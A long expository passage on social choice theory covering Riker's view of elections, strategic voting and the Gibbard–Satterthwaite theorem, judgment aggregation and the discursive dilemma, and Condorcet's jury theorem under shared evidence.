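Riker thought a decision could be legitimate without a popular will behind it, as long as voters could dismiss officials. Officials who fear dismissal have a reason to avoid corruption and oppression, even if no election shows which policies people want. Riker described this power as an "intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto".

Mackie objected that if results are as arbitrary as Riker claims, politicians might lose office whatever they do, so they have no reason to behave well. Dowding answers that "arbitrary" doesn't mean random here, and that elections need only make bad politicians more likely to lose than good ones. This is plausible, but it moves Riker closer to his opponents. For elections to have this effect, voters have to recognise bad government and vote against it often enough to matter, so the results must carry some information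 about what voters think.

Ingham tests Riker's standard with two imaginary systems. In the first, an incumbent loses only if a challenger wins a majority and a hundred dice all come up six. Removal is possible, so the system technically passes, but no politician would worry about it. A stricter standard would require that any majority can be certain of removing an incumbent. Ingham's second system meets that standard. Anyone may run for office, but only members of a privileged class do, and they all want the same policies, which everyone else dislikes. Voters can remove any official, but they have no influence on policy because every replacement wants the same policies.

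Ingham concludes that Riker drew nearly the opposite of the right lesson. Citizens who vote on laws in an assembly control those laws even if their preferences form a cycle, just as a driver who keeps changing their mind still controls the car. Citizens who only elect representatives are more like taxi passengers, who control the route only if the driver would go wherever they asked. We can't describe that kind of control without saying what the passengers want. Representative government therefore depends more than direct democracy does on some idea of what citizens want. Ingham doesn't claim that direct democracy is always better, and citizens who control the laws may still keep changing them without getting anywhere.

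The political scientist Nicholas Miller suggested in 1983 that cycles could be good for democracy. If every winning policy can lose to another, nobody is a permanent loser, and today's losers have a reason to stay in the system. Mackie replies that a system in which any minority could win would be as alarming as an arbitrary dictatorship. If outcomes instead stay near the centre, extreme minorities have little to gain from a cycle. Majorities can also change without a cycle. Suppose five voters' ideal policies are arranged like the five dots on a die. The voter in the middle can form a majority with any two of the others, which gives six possible coalitions, all of which would choose the same central policy.

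John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn, in *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), base legitimacy on the reasons that decision-makers give. Roughly, they require a public chain of reasoning in which each option is better than all those before it by a stated principle, and which no overlooked option could extend. For example, if the principle is majority preference, and majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A in a cycle, a council could consider B and then choose A. If someone objects that a majority prefers C to A, the council can reply that C is not better than every option it has considered, because a majority prefers B to C.

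The council could have defended B or C in the same way, so this reasoning doesn't single out one correct decision, but it does rule some out. In the four-option cycle in which everyone prefers C to D, the council can't defend D. D beats only A, and C beats both of them, so an objector could always extend the chain to C. Patty and Penn's approach therefore avoids the mistake of treating every cycle as a tie. But it doesn't settle who chooses the principle, and a council could pick the one that suits it.

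In *Rule by Multiple Majorities* (2019), Ingham argues that popular control doesn't require the people to act as a single agent with a single will, because many overlapping majorities can each have power over policy at the same time. In an assembly of three, Ana and Ben can pass or block a law together, and so can Ben and Carla, or Ana and Carla. Each pair has this power even if the pairs' preferences conflict. They can't all get their way at once, but any pair could if its members wanted something enough to act together.

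This explains how people can govern themselves even when "what the people want" has no single answer. It also explains what is wrong with rule by a privileged class, under which no majority of outsiders can change policy, however united they are. Whether a majority of citizens in a real country can change policy depends on what officials would do if that majority pressed them, which the formal rules of an election don't settle. Many American proposals have failed despite majority support at every income level, which suggests that even very broad majorities often lack this power.

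## Can a procedure learn what people want when they can gain by misreporting?

An aggregation rule uses the rankings people report, which may not be their true rankings. In the Borda example with five voters, two people who ranked B, A, C could elect B instead of A by reporting B, C, A.

An observer of this election sees three ballots marked A, B, C and two marked B, C, A. The last two voters would have filled in the same ballots if they had sincerely thought C better than A. Changing the aggregation rule can't separate sincere rankings from misreported ones, because any such rule returns the same result whenever the ballots are the same.

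The other side can lie too. Suppose ten people choose among four options using the Borda count, which gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and 0 for a last. Five rank them A, B, C, D and five rank them B, A, C, D. Each group tries to defeat the other's favorite by moving it to the bottom, so the ballots read A, C, D, B and B, C, D, A. A and B get 15 points each and C wins with 20, although all ten people prefer both A and B to C.

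### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Changing the rule doesn't remove the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in an independent proof published in 1975, showed that practically every voting rule sometimes rewards a false ballot. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking, whatever the other ballots say. The theorem is that no strategy-proof rule meets all of these conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

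- It accepts every possible profile.
- It always picks exactly one winner, without using chance.
- At least three alternatives can win, each under some profile.
- No voter is certain to get their favourite among the alternatives that can win.

The last two conditions exclude rules that are strategy-proof for uninteresting reasons. A dictator has no need to lie, and nobody else's ballot matters. With only two options, voters have no reason to lie under majority rule, since voting for the option they like less can only help it win.

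The theorem is closely related to Arrow's. According to *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011), the economist William Vickrey had conjectured that a voting rule is strategy-proof exactly when it satisfies independence and unanimity. One way to prove the theorem is to turn a strategy-proof rule into a collective ranking and then apply Arrow's result. For rankings without ties, the proof is as follows.

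Suppose A wins, and one voter then changes their ballot without moving anything from below A to above it. Under a strategy-proof rule, A must still win. Suppose B won instead. If B was above A on the first ballot, someone who truly held that ranking would gain by submitting the second. If B was below A on the first ballot, it is still below A on the second, so someone who truly held the second ranking would gain by submitting the first.

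We can compare A and B collectively by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and seeing which wins. The previous step implies that one of them must. The order of the options further down can't change the winner, so the comparison depends only on how people rank A against B, as independence requires. If everyone prefers A to B, A is at the top of every ballot and wins, as unanimity requires. Cycles can't occur, because if A wins when A, B and C are all moved to the top, it still wins when B or C drops to third, so A beats both. The resulting ranking meets Arrow's other conditions, so it must have a dictator, and this person's favourite must always win under the original rule.

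The theorem shows only that an opportunity to gain by lying exists somewhere, and one voter rarely decides a large election. Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* reviews research on how often such opportunities arise. For a very large class of rules, and under certain assumptions about how votes vary, a lying group's chance of being able to change the result approaches zero as the electorate grows if the group grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters. If the group grows faster than that, the chance approaches certainty. For a million voters, the square root is 1,000. A group would need to be larger if one option had a clear lead.

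### Ways around the theorem

A rule can be strategy-proof if people's preferences are single-peaked. Suppose the town asks its five residents, who wanted library budgets of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 million, for their favourite amounts and adopts the median, 4 million. The resident who wants 9 million gains nothing by asking for 90 million, since the median stays at 4 million. That resident could change the median only by asking for less than 4 million, which would lower it. If the town used the average instead, honest answers would give 4.6 million, and the same resident could raise it to 9 million by asking for 31 million.

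This protection disappears if some residents' preferences have more than one peak. For example, someone might want either a good library or none because they think a mediocre one would waste money. The town could ban such rankings, but Conitzer and Walsh point out that this would just force the people who hold them to misreport.

Another way to make a procedure strategy-proof is to use chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, described two such lotteries. One elects the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot. The other draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them. In the earlier election with 55 voters and five winners, these lotteries would have given the candidates very different chances.

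| Candidate | Random ballot | Random pair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 0% |
| B | 22% | 10% |
| C | 18% | 20% |
| D | 16% | 30% |
| E | 11% | 40% |

The random ballot favours A, whom most voters rank last. The random pair does better here, but it can draw two options that everyone dislikes. Gibbard proved that when voters rank the options without ties, every strategy-proof lottery is a mixture of schemes in which only one voter's ballot counts and schemes in which only two fixed options can win. If there are at least three options and the lottery must never choose one when there is another that everyone prefers, it has to be a random dictatorship, which draws one voter, perhaps with unequal chances, and chooses that voter's favourite.

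Random dictatorship is poor at finding compromises. Suppose two people each value their own favourite at 10, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 9. Drawing one ballot at random gives each an expected value of 5 and never selects the compromise. Gibbard showed that a strategy-proof scheme that always avoids such losses must have a single, permanent dictator. He called the kind of mixtures his theorem allows "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". They might still be useful for finding out what people want. Under a random ballot, voters have a reason to name their true favourite, so counting all the ballots would give an honest tally of first choices, even though only one ballot decided the outcome.

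Payments can also make honest reporting each person's best strategy. Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a method for this, now called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, between 1961 and 1973. Each person reports, in money, how much more they value one option than another, and the group adopts the option with the larger total reported value. Anyone whose report changes the result pays an amount equal to the others' combined loss from that change.

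| Person | Prefers | By | Result without this person | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Pool | £50 | Library, 70–0 | £0 |
| Ben | Library | £30 | Pool, 50–40 | £10 |
| Carla | Library | £40 | Pool, 50–30 | £20 |

The library wins by £70 to £50. To get the pool, Ana would have to claim that it was worth more than £70 to her. She would then owe £70, the loss to Ben and Carla, for something she values at £50. Ben can't lower his payment by understating the library's value to him, because the payment depends only on what the others report. If he reports less than £10, he loses a library worth £30 to him. The theorem doesn't apply to this mechanism because the mechanism doesn't allow for every possible preference. It assumes that everyone prefers paying less to paying more and can put a price on each option.

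The £30 that Ben and Carla pay has to leave the group. If Ana received it, she could get more money by exaggerating how much she wanted the pool, as long as she didn't win. Ben and Carla can also cheat together. If each claims that the library is worth £100, neither claim alone changes the result, so they get the library and pay nothing. Another problem is that a rich person can offer more than a poor person who wants the pool just as badly. Quadratic voting, in which people buy extra votes at a rising price, has the same problem if they pay with their own money.

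Computer scientists have proposed a different kind of protection, a rule that people can manipulate in principle but can't work out how to manipulate. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed in 1989 that finding a successful false ballot can be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Under instant runoff, the problem is NP-hard even for one voter who knows all the other ballots. Under the Borda count, one voter can easily find the best lie, but the problem is NP-hard for two voters acting together.

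NP-hardness gives limited protection against manipulation because it concerns the worst cases as the number of candidates grows. With five candidates, a manipulator can try all 120 possible rankings. Conitzer and Walsh describe experiments in which a program often found ways to manipulate instant runoff quickly, even with hundreds of candidates. For the Borda count, a simple method finds a successful plan that uses at most one more manipulator than the minimum. Ordinary voters are probably limited more by not knowing other people's ballots than by a lack of computing power. Hidalgo's software agents might have both the information and the computing power, and an agent designed to get its user the best result would sometimes have to misreport that user's preferences.

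### How many people vote strategically?

Strategic voting is hard to measure because researchers see votes but not preferences. The political economist Jörg Spenkuch cites a proof by Arianna Degan and Antonio Merlo that, for any single election, there is some set of preferences under which every vote is sincere. Surveys don't solve the problem, since their estimates can differ by a factor of seven depending on how the questions are asked.

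*On the Extent of Strategic Voting* (Spenkuch, 2013) compares the two votes each German voter casts at the same time, one for a party's list and one for a local candidate. The list vote mostly determines how many seats each party gets, so nearly everyone does best by choosing the party they want to gain a seat. The local candidate with the most votes wins the district, so people who support a candidate with no chance have a reason to choose someone else.

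Suppose a party's list does 10 points better in one neighbourhood than in another. Its local candidate should also do about 10 points better there if everyone votes sincerely, but no better if the candidate has no chance and everyone votes strategically. Using data from the 2005 and 2009 elections, Spenkuch estimated that about 35 percent of voters abandon their favourite candidate when that candidate can't win. Without strategic voting, about one district in ten would have had a different winner, though these changes would have partly cancelled out in the national distribution of seats. The estimate depends on which candidates voters thought had a chance, but more than 25 ways of classifying them gave similar results.

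Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, estimated that between 63 and 85 percent of Japanese voters were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 percent of those strategic voters voted for someone other than their favourite. Strategic voters still vote for their favourite when that favourite is a front-runner. These estimates imply that roughly 1 to 4 percent of all voters deserted their first choice, which is compatible with Spenkuch's 35 percent for Germany because his figure covers only people whose favourite had no chance.

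Some voters will even vote against their party to help it win a seat. In Germany's 2005 election, one district voted late because a candidate had died. The other results were already known, and a flaw in the system meant that a party could gain a seat by getting fewer votes there. Spenkuch's *Please don't vote for me* used this case to estimate that at least 9 percent of voters were strategic. But people don't seem to be purely calculating. Spenkuch's *Expressive vs. strategic voters* (2018) found that German voting fitted neither a model in which voters care only about affecting the result nor one in which they simply enjoy supporting their favourite.

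British elections give voters a strong incentive to desert weak candidates. In *The Liberal Democrats in 2024*, Griffiths, Green and Fieldhouse (2024) found that 44 percent of 2019 Labour voters switched to the Liberal Democrats in 2024 where that party was the main challenger to the Conservatives, and far fewer switched elsewhere. Some of the 44 percent may have come to prefer the Liberal Democrats, so the figure isn't a pure measure of tactical voting. Best for Britain's *2024 General Election Impact Report* puts tactical voting at 17 percent nationwide, but the group campaigns for tactical voting and has an interest in a high number.

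### Reading results as wishes

Strategic voting makes party totals an unreliable guide to support. The Liberal Democrats won about 12 percent of the British vote in both 2019 and 2024, but the makeup of that vote changed. By 2024 it included many Labour supporters in some districts, while some Liberal Democrat supporters voted Labour in others. In *The Most Disproportionate UK Election*, Miori and Green attribute part of both parties' large gains in seats to this exchange of votes.

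An outsider can still learn something from such votes, though Riker was right that strategic voting hides part of what people want. A Labour supporter who votes Liberal Democrat to defeat a Conservative really does prefer the Liberal Democrat to the Conservative, whereas the Borda voters who put C above A stated a preference they didn't have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dowding and Martin van Hees call the Labour supporter's kind of vote "sincere" manipulation and consider it harmless. When voters agree on which two candidates can win, a plurality result is therefore good evidence of which of the two more people prefer, whether or not they voted strategically, but poor evidence about the other candidates.

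Strategic voting can hide important information about what voters want. Conitzer and Walsh describe a third candidate whom most voters like but nobody expects to win. Voters abandon the candidate to avoid wasting their votes, and the low total then seems to confirm that the candidate was unpopular. This can happen even if every voter knows that the candidate is well liked, as long as they don't realise that others know it too. Strategic voting may also give some groups more influence than others. In recent British elections, older and richer people voted more strategically than younger and poorer people.

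Opinion polls avoid much of this misreporting because their results aren't binding, so respondents have little to gain by lying. This makes polls a useful check on election results. But if a government promised to enact whatever a poll of a thousand people favoured, each respondent would have far more influence than an ordinary voter, and so a stronger reason to misreport. People who rate an AI system's answers would also have a stronger reason to misreport if they knew how their ratings would change the system.

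## Can a group's judgments and reasons be combined without contradiction?

A group that votes on several connected questions can contradict itself, even if everyone answers honestly. Arrow's theorem describes this kind of problem for rankings, which mostly express what people want. Judgment aggregation, which combines individuals' yes-or-no judgments on logically connected propositions, has a similar problem that legal scholars noticed in the courts.

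Suppose three judges are hearing a claim for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge applies the law correctly. But if the court followed the majority on every question, it would hold that the defendant broke a valid contract and isn't liable. A majority, Judges 1 and 3, finds the contract valid, and a different majority, Judges 2 and 3, finds a breach. Only Judge 3 finds both, so only Judge 3 finds the defendant liable.

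### From courts to other groups

In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager argued that a court will decide consistently from one case to the next if every judge does. They found that coherence in each judge's decisions does not guarantee coherence in the court's, which also depends on whether the judges agree about what makes a body of law coherent. In *The One and the Many* (1993), they examined cases like the one above and called the problem the doctrinal paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson had found a problem with the same structure in 1837.

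The philosopher Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, gave the problem a more general name, the "discursive dilemma." He chose "discursive" because the problem can affect any group that decides based on reasons, whether or not it has a legal doctrine, and "dilemma" because the group has to choose between two unattractive options, which isn't strictly a paradox.

One of his examples is a company owned by its workers, who are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. In a version with three conditions, the workers agree that they should do this only if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each of three workers doubts a different condition, so every condition has a two-to-one majority, but all three oppose giving up the pay rise. If they voted on each condition and let those results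 settle the decision, they would adopt a plan that none of them supports.

The problem also arises when one reason out of several would be enough. Suppose the workers agree to introduce a time clock if it would raise productivity or if it would reassure them that everyone is doing their share. One worker believes only the first claim, another believes only the second, and the third believes neither. The workers reject each reason by two to one, but two of the three want the clock.

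### List and Pettit's theorem

A different voting rule might seem to solve the problem. The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that no rule meets all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- Rational output: the group accepts either each proposition or its negation, never both, and accepts whatever follows from the propositions it has accepted.
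- Anonymity: swapping two people's judgments changes nothing.
- Systematicity: whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on who accepts it, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge two independent claims, such as "there was a contract" and "there was a breach", along with "both are true" and "not both are true".

The proof starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many people accept it. In the three-judge case, two judges accept "contract", two accept "breach" and two accept "not both". The group must therefore accept all three propositions or none. It can't accept all three, because they contradict each other. If it accepts none, it must accept "both", because it has to accept either "both" or "not both". But "both" implies "contract",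 which the group hasn't accepted.

The same argument works for five judges, seven judges and so on. Each step adds one judge who accepts both claims and one who rejects both, so each of the three propositions gains one supporter. If the number of judges is even and half of them accept "both", then "both" and "not both" have equal support, so the group must accept the two propositions together or accept neither.

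Systematicity is more demanding than Arrow's condition of independence, which requires only that each question be decided by the votes on that question alone. Systematicity adds that the same number of votes must always have the same effect. A court could satisfy independence by answering yes to a question if every judge says yes to it, and no otherwise. This rule never produces a contradiction, because the judges all find liability exactly when they all find a contract and all find a breach. It also has no dictator and respects unanimity. However, it lets a single judge clear the defendant. In the three-judge case, it answers no to all three questions, overriding the majority on both the contract and the breach.

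Rankings cannot avoid contradiction in this way. Suppose a two-member group ranks A above B above C by default, and reverses the order of two alternatives only if both members agree. One member ranks them C, A, B and the other ranks them B, C, A. They disagree about whether A is better than B, and about whether B is better than C, so the group keeps A above B and B above C. But both prefer C to A, so the group also puts C above A, which creates a cycle.

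Arrow's theorem can nevertheless be seen as a special case of judgment aggregation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a ranking is a set of judgments such as "A is preferable to B", connected by the constraint of transitivity. A general theorem, due to Franz Dietrich and Christian List and to Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman, yields Arrow's result for rankings without ties. It applies when a chain of inferences, with suitable further assumptions at each step, can lead from any proposition to any other. Rankings meet this condition, but the court's questions don't. In the court's case, a chain can lead from a yes to a no but never from a no to a yes, which is why the rule of unanimous yeses works there.

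### Which questions cause the trouble

Arrow's problem arises when there are three or more alternatives. In judgment aggregation, the number of questions matters less than how they are connected. Dietrich and List, and independently Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, showed that majority voting can produce a contradiction if and only if the possible answers include three or more statements that can't all be true together, but where dropping any one would let the rest be true together. In the court example, these statements are "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable".

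Two conflicting statements can't both win a majority, because any two majorities share at least one member, who would have to believe both. But three majorities may have no member in common, so three statements that can't all be true can sometimes each win a majority.

Majority votes therefore give consistent answers to many lists of questions. A town could ask its residents whether the library's budget should be at least 2 million, at least 4 million and at least 7 million. Any contradiction would include two conflicting answers, such as yes to 7 million and no to 4 million, so the majority's answers are always consistent. But if the town asks whether to build a pool, whether to build a library and whether it can afford only one of them, majorities could say yes to all three.

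A risky list of questions produces no contradiction if people's opinions fit a certain pattern. List showed that an odd-numbered group is safe if its members can stand in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every question, so its answers are consistent because that person's are. The median voter prevails in a similar way when preferences are single-peaked. The three judges can't be arranged in such a row, since the majority's answers don't match any judge's.

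### Choosing which majority to override

A court that wants consistent answers in the three-judge case has to override a majority or leave something undecided. The main procedures give different results.

| Procedure | Contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote on the conclusion | Undecided | Undecided | No |
| Priority: liability, contract, breach | Yes | No | No |
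| Priority: liability, breach, contract | No | Yes | No |
| Nearest consistent set | Three-way tie | Three-way tie | Three-way tie |

In the premise-based procedure, the court votes on the contract and the breach, then derives liability from the results. Here that overrides the two judges who think the defendant isn't liable. When the law requires both premises, this procedure can only help the claimant compared with a direct vote on liability. Any majority for liability is also a majority for each premise, but there can be a majority for each premise without a majority for liability. When either premise would be enough, as with the time clock, the procedure makes a yes harder to reach than a direct vote does. Whoever formulates the question therefore has some power over the answer.

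It also gives judges a reason to misreport their views. Judge 1 believes there was a contract but no breach. By voting "no contract", Judge 1 could secure the verdict they think is right.

In the conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on liability. The court follows the majority's verdict but has no agreed reason for it, so other people who signed the same contract won't learn whether it is valid.

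Under a priority rule, the group answers the questions in a fixed order, following the majority on each one unless its earlier answers already imply the opposite. If liability comes first, the defendant wins, and the order of the other two questions determines the reason. If liability comes last, the defendant loses. Whoever sets the order therefore has a power much like that of a chair who controls the agenda in a majority cycle.

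Grossi and Pigozzi's textbook *Judgment Aggregation* covers distance-based rules, which pick the consistent set of answers nearest to the members' own. One way to measure distance is to count how many of the members' individual answers a set contradicts. In the three-judge case, each judge's own set contradicts four of the nine answers, and the only other consistent set (no, no, no) contradicts five. The three judges' sets therefore tie, so whoever breaks the tie decides the case.

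Larger courts can avoid the tie. Suppose that of seven judges, three accept both premises, two accept only the contract and two accept only the breach. The majorities are 5–2 for a contract, 5–2 for a breach and 4–3 against liability. The rule overturns the narrowest majority, so the defendant is liable. This seems a reasonable way to override as little opinion as possible, but the result depends on which questions are asked. In the three-judge case, adding "must the defendant pay damages?", which always has the same answer as the liability question, would count the opposition to liability twice. The sets with no liability would then contradict fewer answers than the set with liability, and the defendant would win.

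A court could also accept a claim only when more than two thirds of its judges agree. That prevents contradictions here, but each majority in the case is exactly two thirds, so the court would decide nothing.

Kornhauser and Sager thought courts should decide case by case whether to vote on the premises or on the conclusion. They proposed a "metavote", in which judges discuss the choice of method and then vote on it. The judges would consider, among other things, how serious the consequences are and whether the verdict or the reasoning matters more. With a metavote, judges at least choose the method openly. But Judges 1 and 2 already know that a vote on the conclusion would give them the verdict they favour, so unless they set that knowledge aside, the metavote will repeat the vote on liability.

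### A result that nobody voted for

Answers to logically unconnected questions can't contradict each other, but separate votes on them can still produce a strange combination. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) showed that in a referendum on three proposals, the winning set of answers can be the one the fewest voters chose. Suppose one voter supports the first and second proposals, another the first and third, and another the second and third. All three proposals pass by two to one, although nobody voted for all three.

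With 13 voters, the winning combination can be the only one that nobody chose. In the example below, the letters stand for a Democrat (D) or Republican (R) as president, senator and representative, in that order.

| Combination | DDD | DDR | DRD | RDD | DRR | RDR | RRD | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The Republican wins the presidency and Democrats win the other two offices, each by 7 votes to 6, but no voter chose that combination (RDD).

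Brams and colleagues also found a real case in Los Angeles County, where voters decided on 28 statewide propositions in November 1990. None of the roughly 1.8 million ballots matched the county's majority answers on all 28, though this is less surprising given the about 268 million possible combinations of yes and no. Three related propositions on environmental bonds are better evidence. The majority approved the first and third and rejected the second, a combination that fewer than 6 percent of voters supported, while 26 percent voted yes to all three and 25 percent voted no to all three.

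Such a result isn't necessarily bad. Brams and colleagues proved, for three yes-or-no votes, that the winning combination is the one that agrees with the most individual answers. In the three-voter referendum, passing all three proposals matches six of the nine answers, while any one voter's own combination matches only five. Passing all three is therefore a sensible compromise if people judge each proposal on its own merits. But if each voter wanted exactly two projects because the town can't afford three, they might all consider passing all three the worst result, and their ballots would look the same. Hidalgo's software agents, which would vote on every bill, would have the same problem unless they also learned what their users think of combinations of bills.

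Letting people vote on whole combinations creates other problems. With 28 propositions, there are too many combinations for any voter to rank, and one could win with a tiny share of first choices. In Los Angeles County, even the most common ballot, which left every proposition blank, made up only 1.75 percent of the total.

People can also vote on the issues one at a time, knowing the earlier results. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* models this with perfectly rational voters who know one another's preferences. In some cases the winning combination is near the bottom of every voter's ranking, and changing the order of the issues can't always prevent that. The result doesn't show how often such cases would arise.

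Majority cycles are an example of the same paradox. Suppose the three questions are whether A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. In a cycle, a majority says yes to each question, even though no voter with a transitive ranking could say yes to all three.

### Can a group be a rational agent?

List and Pettit argue that groups often need consistent judgments because they have to act on them. They give the example of a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose the party refuses to borrow, and its members are divided like the three judges. A majority supports each of the first two policies, but a majority also opposes the spending cuts needed to pay for them. If the party follows the majority each time, it will have promised something impossible.

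The party can restore consistency by cutting other spending against the majority's wishes or by giving up one of its earlier commitments. Pettit describes a procedure in which the members vote on each issue and revise one of the results only if the results conflict. The majority vote on a question then doesn't always determine the party's position on it. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argued that a group organised in this way can be a rational agent in its own right, with beliefs and goals that differ from those of most of its members. The members' attitudes and the way the group is organised still determine what the group believes, so this doesn't require a mysterious group mind.

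This is partly convincing. A company can promise to deliver goods, keep a record of the promise and act on it even after most of its staff regret it. But consistency alone is weak evidence that the group is doing the reasoning, since a dictator's judgments are consistent too. When majority judgments conflict, someone has to decide which one to override. List and Pettit observe that in many companies the directors have this authority, subject to appeal and perhaps a shareholder revolt. In such companies, the group's rationality may be mostly that of its directors.

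Pettit also argued that a group should, where possible, reason collectively and follow its members' votes on the premises. As Kornhauser and Sager describe his view, a group is justified in imposing a decision on its members only if it has democratically committed itself to the reasons for the decision and the members have had a chance to contest them. Both the defendant and the claimant in the three-judge case could fairly ask for this. Otherwise, the claimant would hear that the defendant broke a valid contract but owes nothing.

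In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) objected that this isn't a good standard for every group. They imagined three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food, while Jane cares only about distance, and the bistro is closer. Patricia thinks the bistro has better food, but Lisa and Jane think the rib restaurant does. If the friends voted on reasons, they would decide to choose by food quality and then pick the rib restaurant. But Patricia and Jane want the bistro, so the three should go there. People are entitled to their preferences whatever their reasons, and many political decisions, such as which projects to fund, mostly combine preferences.

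Kornhauser and Sager also doubted that voting on reasons is always best when people make judgments. People can be more or less sure of a premise, and a yes-or-no vote ignores this. A judge who is 70 percent sure there was a contract and, independently, 70 percent sure there was a breach should be only 49 percent sure of both. That judge would vote yes on each premise, yet has more reason to reject liability than to accept it.

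Kornhauser and Sager's best example concerns a proposal to ease restrictions on abortion. A third of a community wants to keep the restrictions because they believe abortion takes a person's life. Another third opposes the restrictions because they violate gender equality, and the last third because they violate women's autonomy. Neither equality nor autonomy has majority support as a reason, so a vote on those reasons would keep the restrictions, even though two thirds of the community think they are unjust. Members of that majority may be surer that the restrictions are unjust than of any theory about why. Kornhauser and Sager conclude that this shared judgment is itself a good reason to change the law. In their reply, *On the many as one*, List and Pettit agreed with several of Kornhauser and Sager's claims but thought the pair had missed important details and had not taken a fully general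 view.

The abortion example shows a serious problem for anyone who wants a government to follow the public's reason instead of its will. In a court, legal doctrine specifies which questions are the premises. A legislature has no such list, and as Kornhauser and Sager point out, what its members vote on depends on a largely arbitrary sequence of motions and amendments. The public agrees even less about which beliefs support which policies. Someone could choose the premises for the public and derive a consistent programme from the majority's answers, but a different choice of premises could produce a different programme from the same opinions.

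## Do many votes add up to sound judgment?

A group can answer a list of questions consistently and still be wrong about all of them. Condorcet's *Essai* of 1785 contains the main mathematical argument that a majority is likely to be right. If the argument holds, the public can supply a government with reason as well as will.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a question that has a correct answer, such as whether a bridge can carry lorries. The theorem makes two assumptions. Each voter has the same probability, p, of being right, and p is above one half. The voters' errors are also independent, so anyone who knows the true answer learns nothing about one voter's ballot from another's. The probability that the majority is right is then

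P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. The theorem says that P(n) rises as n grows and approaches 1.

If each of three voters is right 55 percent of the time, all three are right 16.6 percent of the time and exactly two are right 40.8 percent of the time, so the majority is right about 57 percent of the time. A majority of 101 such voters is right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. The votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time. Tails often outnumber heads in a few tosses, but over many tosses the share of heads settles close to 55 percent.

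If each voter is right only 45 percent of the time, the same arithmetic makes the majority less likely to be right as the group grows. The majority is right about 16 percent of the time with 101 voters and less than 0.1 percent of the time with 1,001.

An election result can't show whether voters are better or worse than chance at picking the right answer. In a very large electorate of independent voters, the share of correct votes almost exactly equals each voter's chance of being right. If a referendum splits 52 to 48, either 52 percent of the voters were right or 48 percent were, and the count is the same in both cases. Anyone who uses Condorcet's jury theorem to defend democracy therefore needs separate evidence that voters are better than chance on the question being decided.

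### Shared evidence

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, voters usually share evidence and ways of thinking. A lying witness who convinces one juror will probably convince the others.

Suppose the evidence that reaches the public is sound on three questions out of four and misleading on the fourth. Each voter is right 60 percent of the time when the evidence is sound and 40 percent of the time when it is misleading. Each voter is right 55 percent of the time on average, as before, but a majority vote in a large electorate is right much less often than it would be if voters' errors were independent.

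| Voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 11 | 63% | 63% |
| 101 | 84% | 74% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 75% |

The group gets almost every question right when the evidence is sound and almost every question wrong when it is misleading. Adding voters can't raise the group's accuracy above 75 percent.

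Voters' errors can be independent within each state of the evidence, but Condorcet's result then requires voters to be better than chance in every state, including those where the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, made a weaker assumption, that voters' accuracy exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount, as in the example, where 60 percent accuracy is three times as common as 40 percent. They proved that larger groups are still more accurate than smaller ones, but that their accuracy approaches a limit equal to the probability that the evidence favours the truth plus half the probability that it favours neither side.

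This is a more believable defence of large electorates than Condorcet's, in which educating voters hardly matters because a big enough crowd is almost infallible even if each voter is right only 51 percent of the time. In the revised version, a country of millions gains nothing noticeable from another million voters, but it gains a great deal if the evidence misleads people less often.

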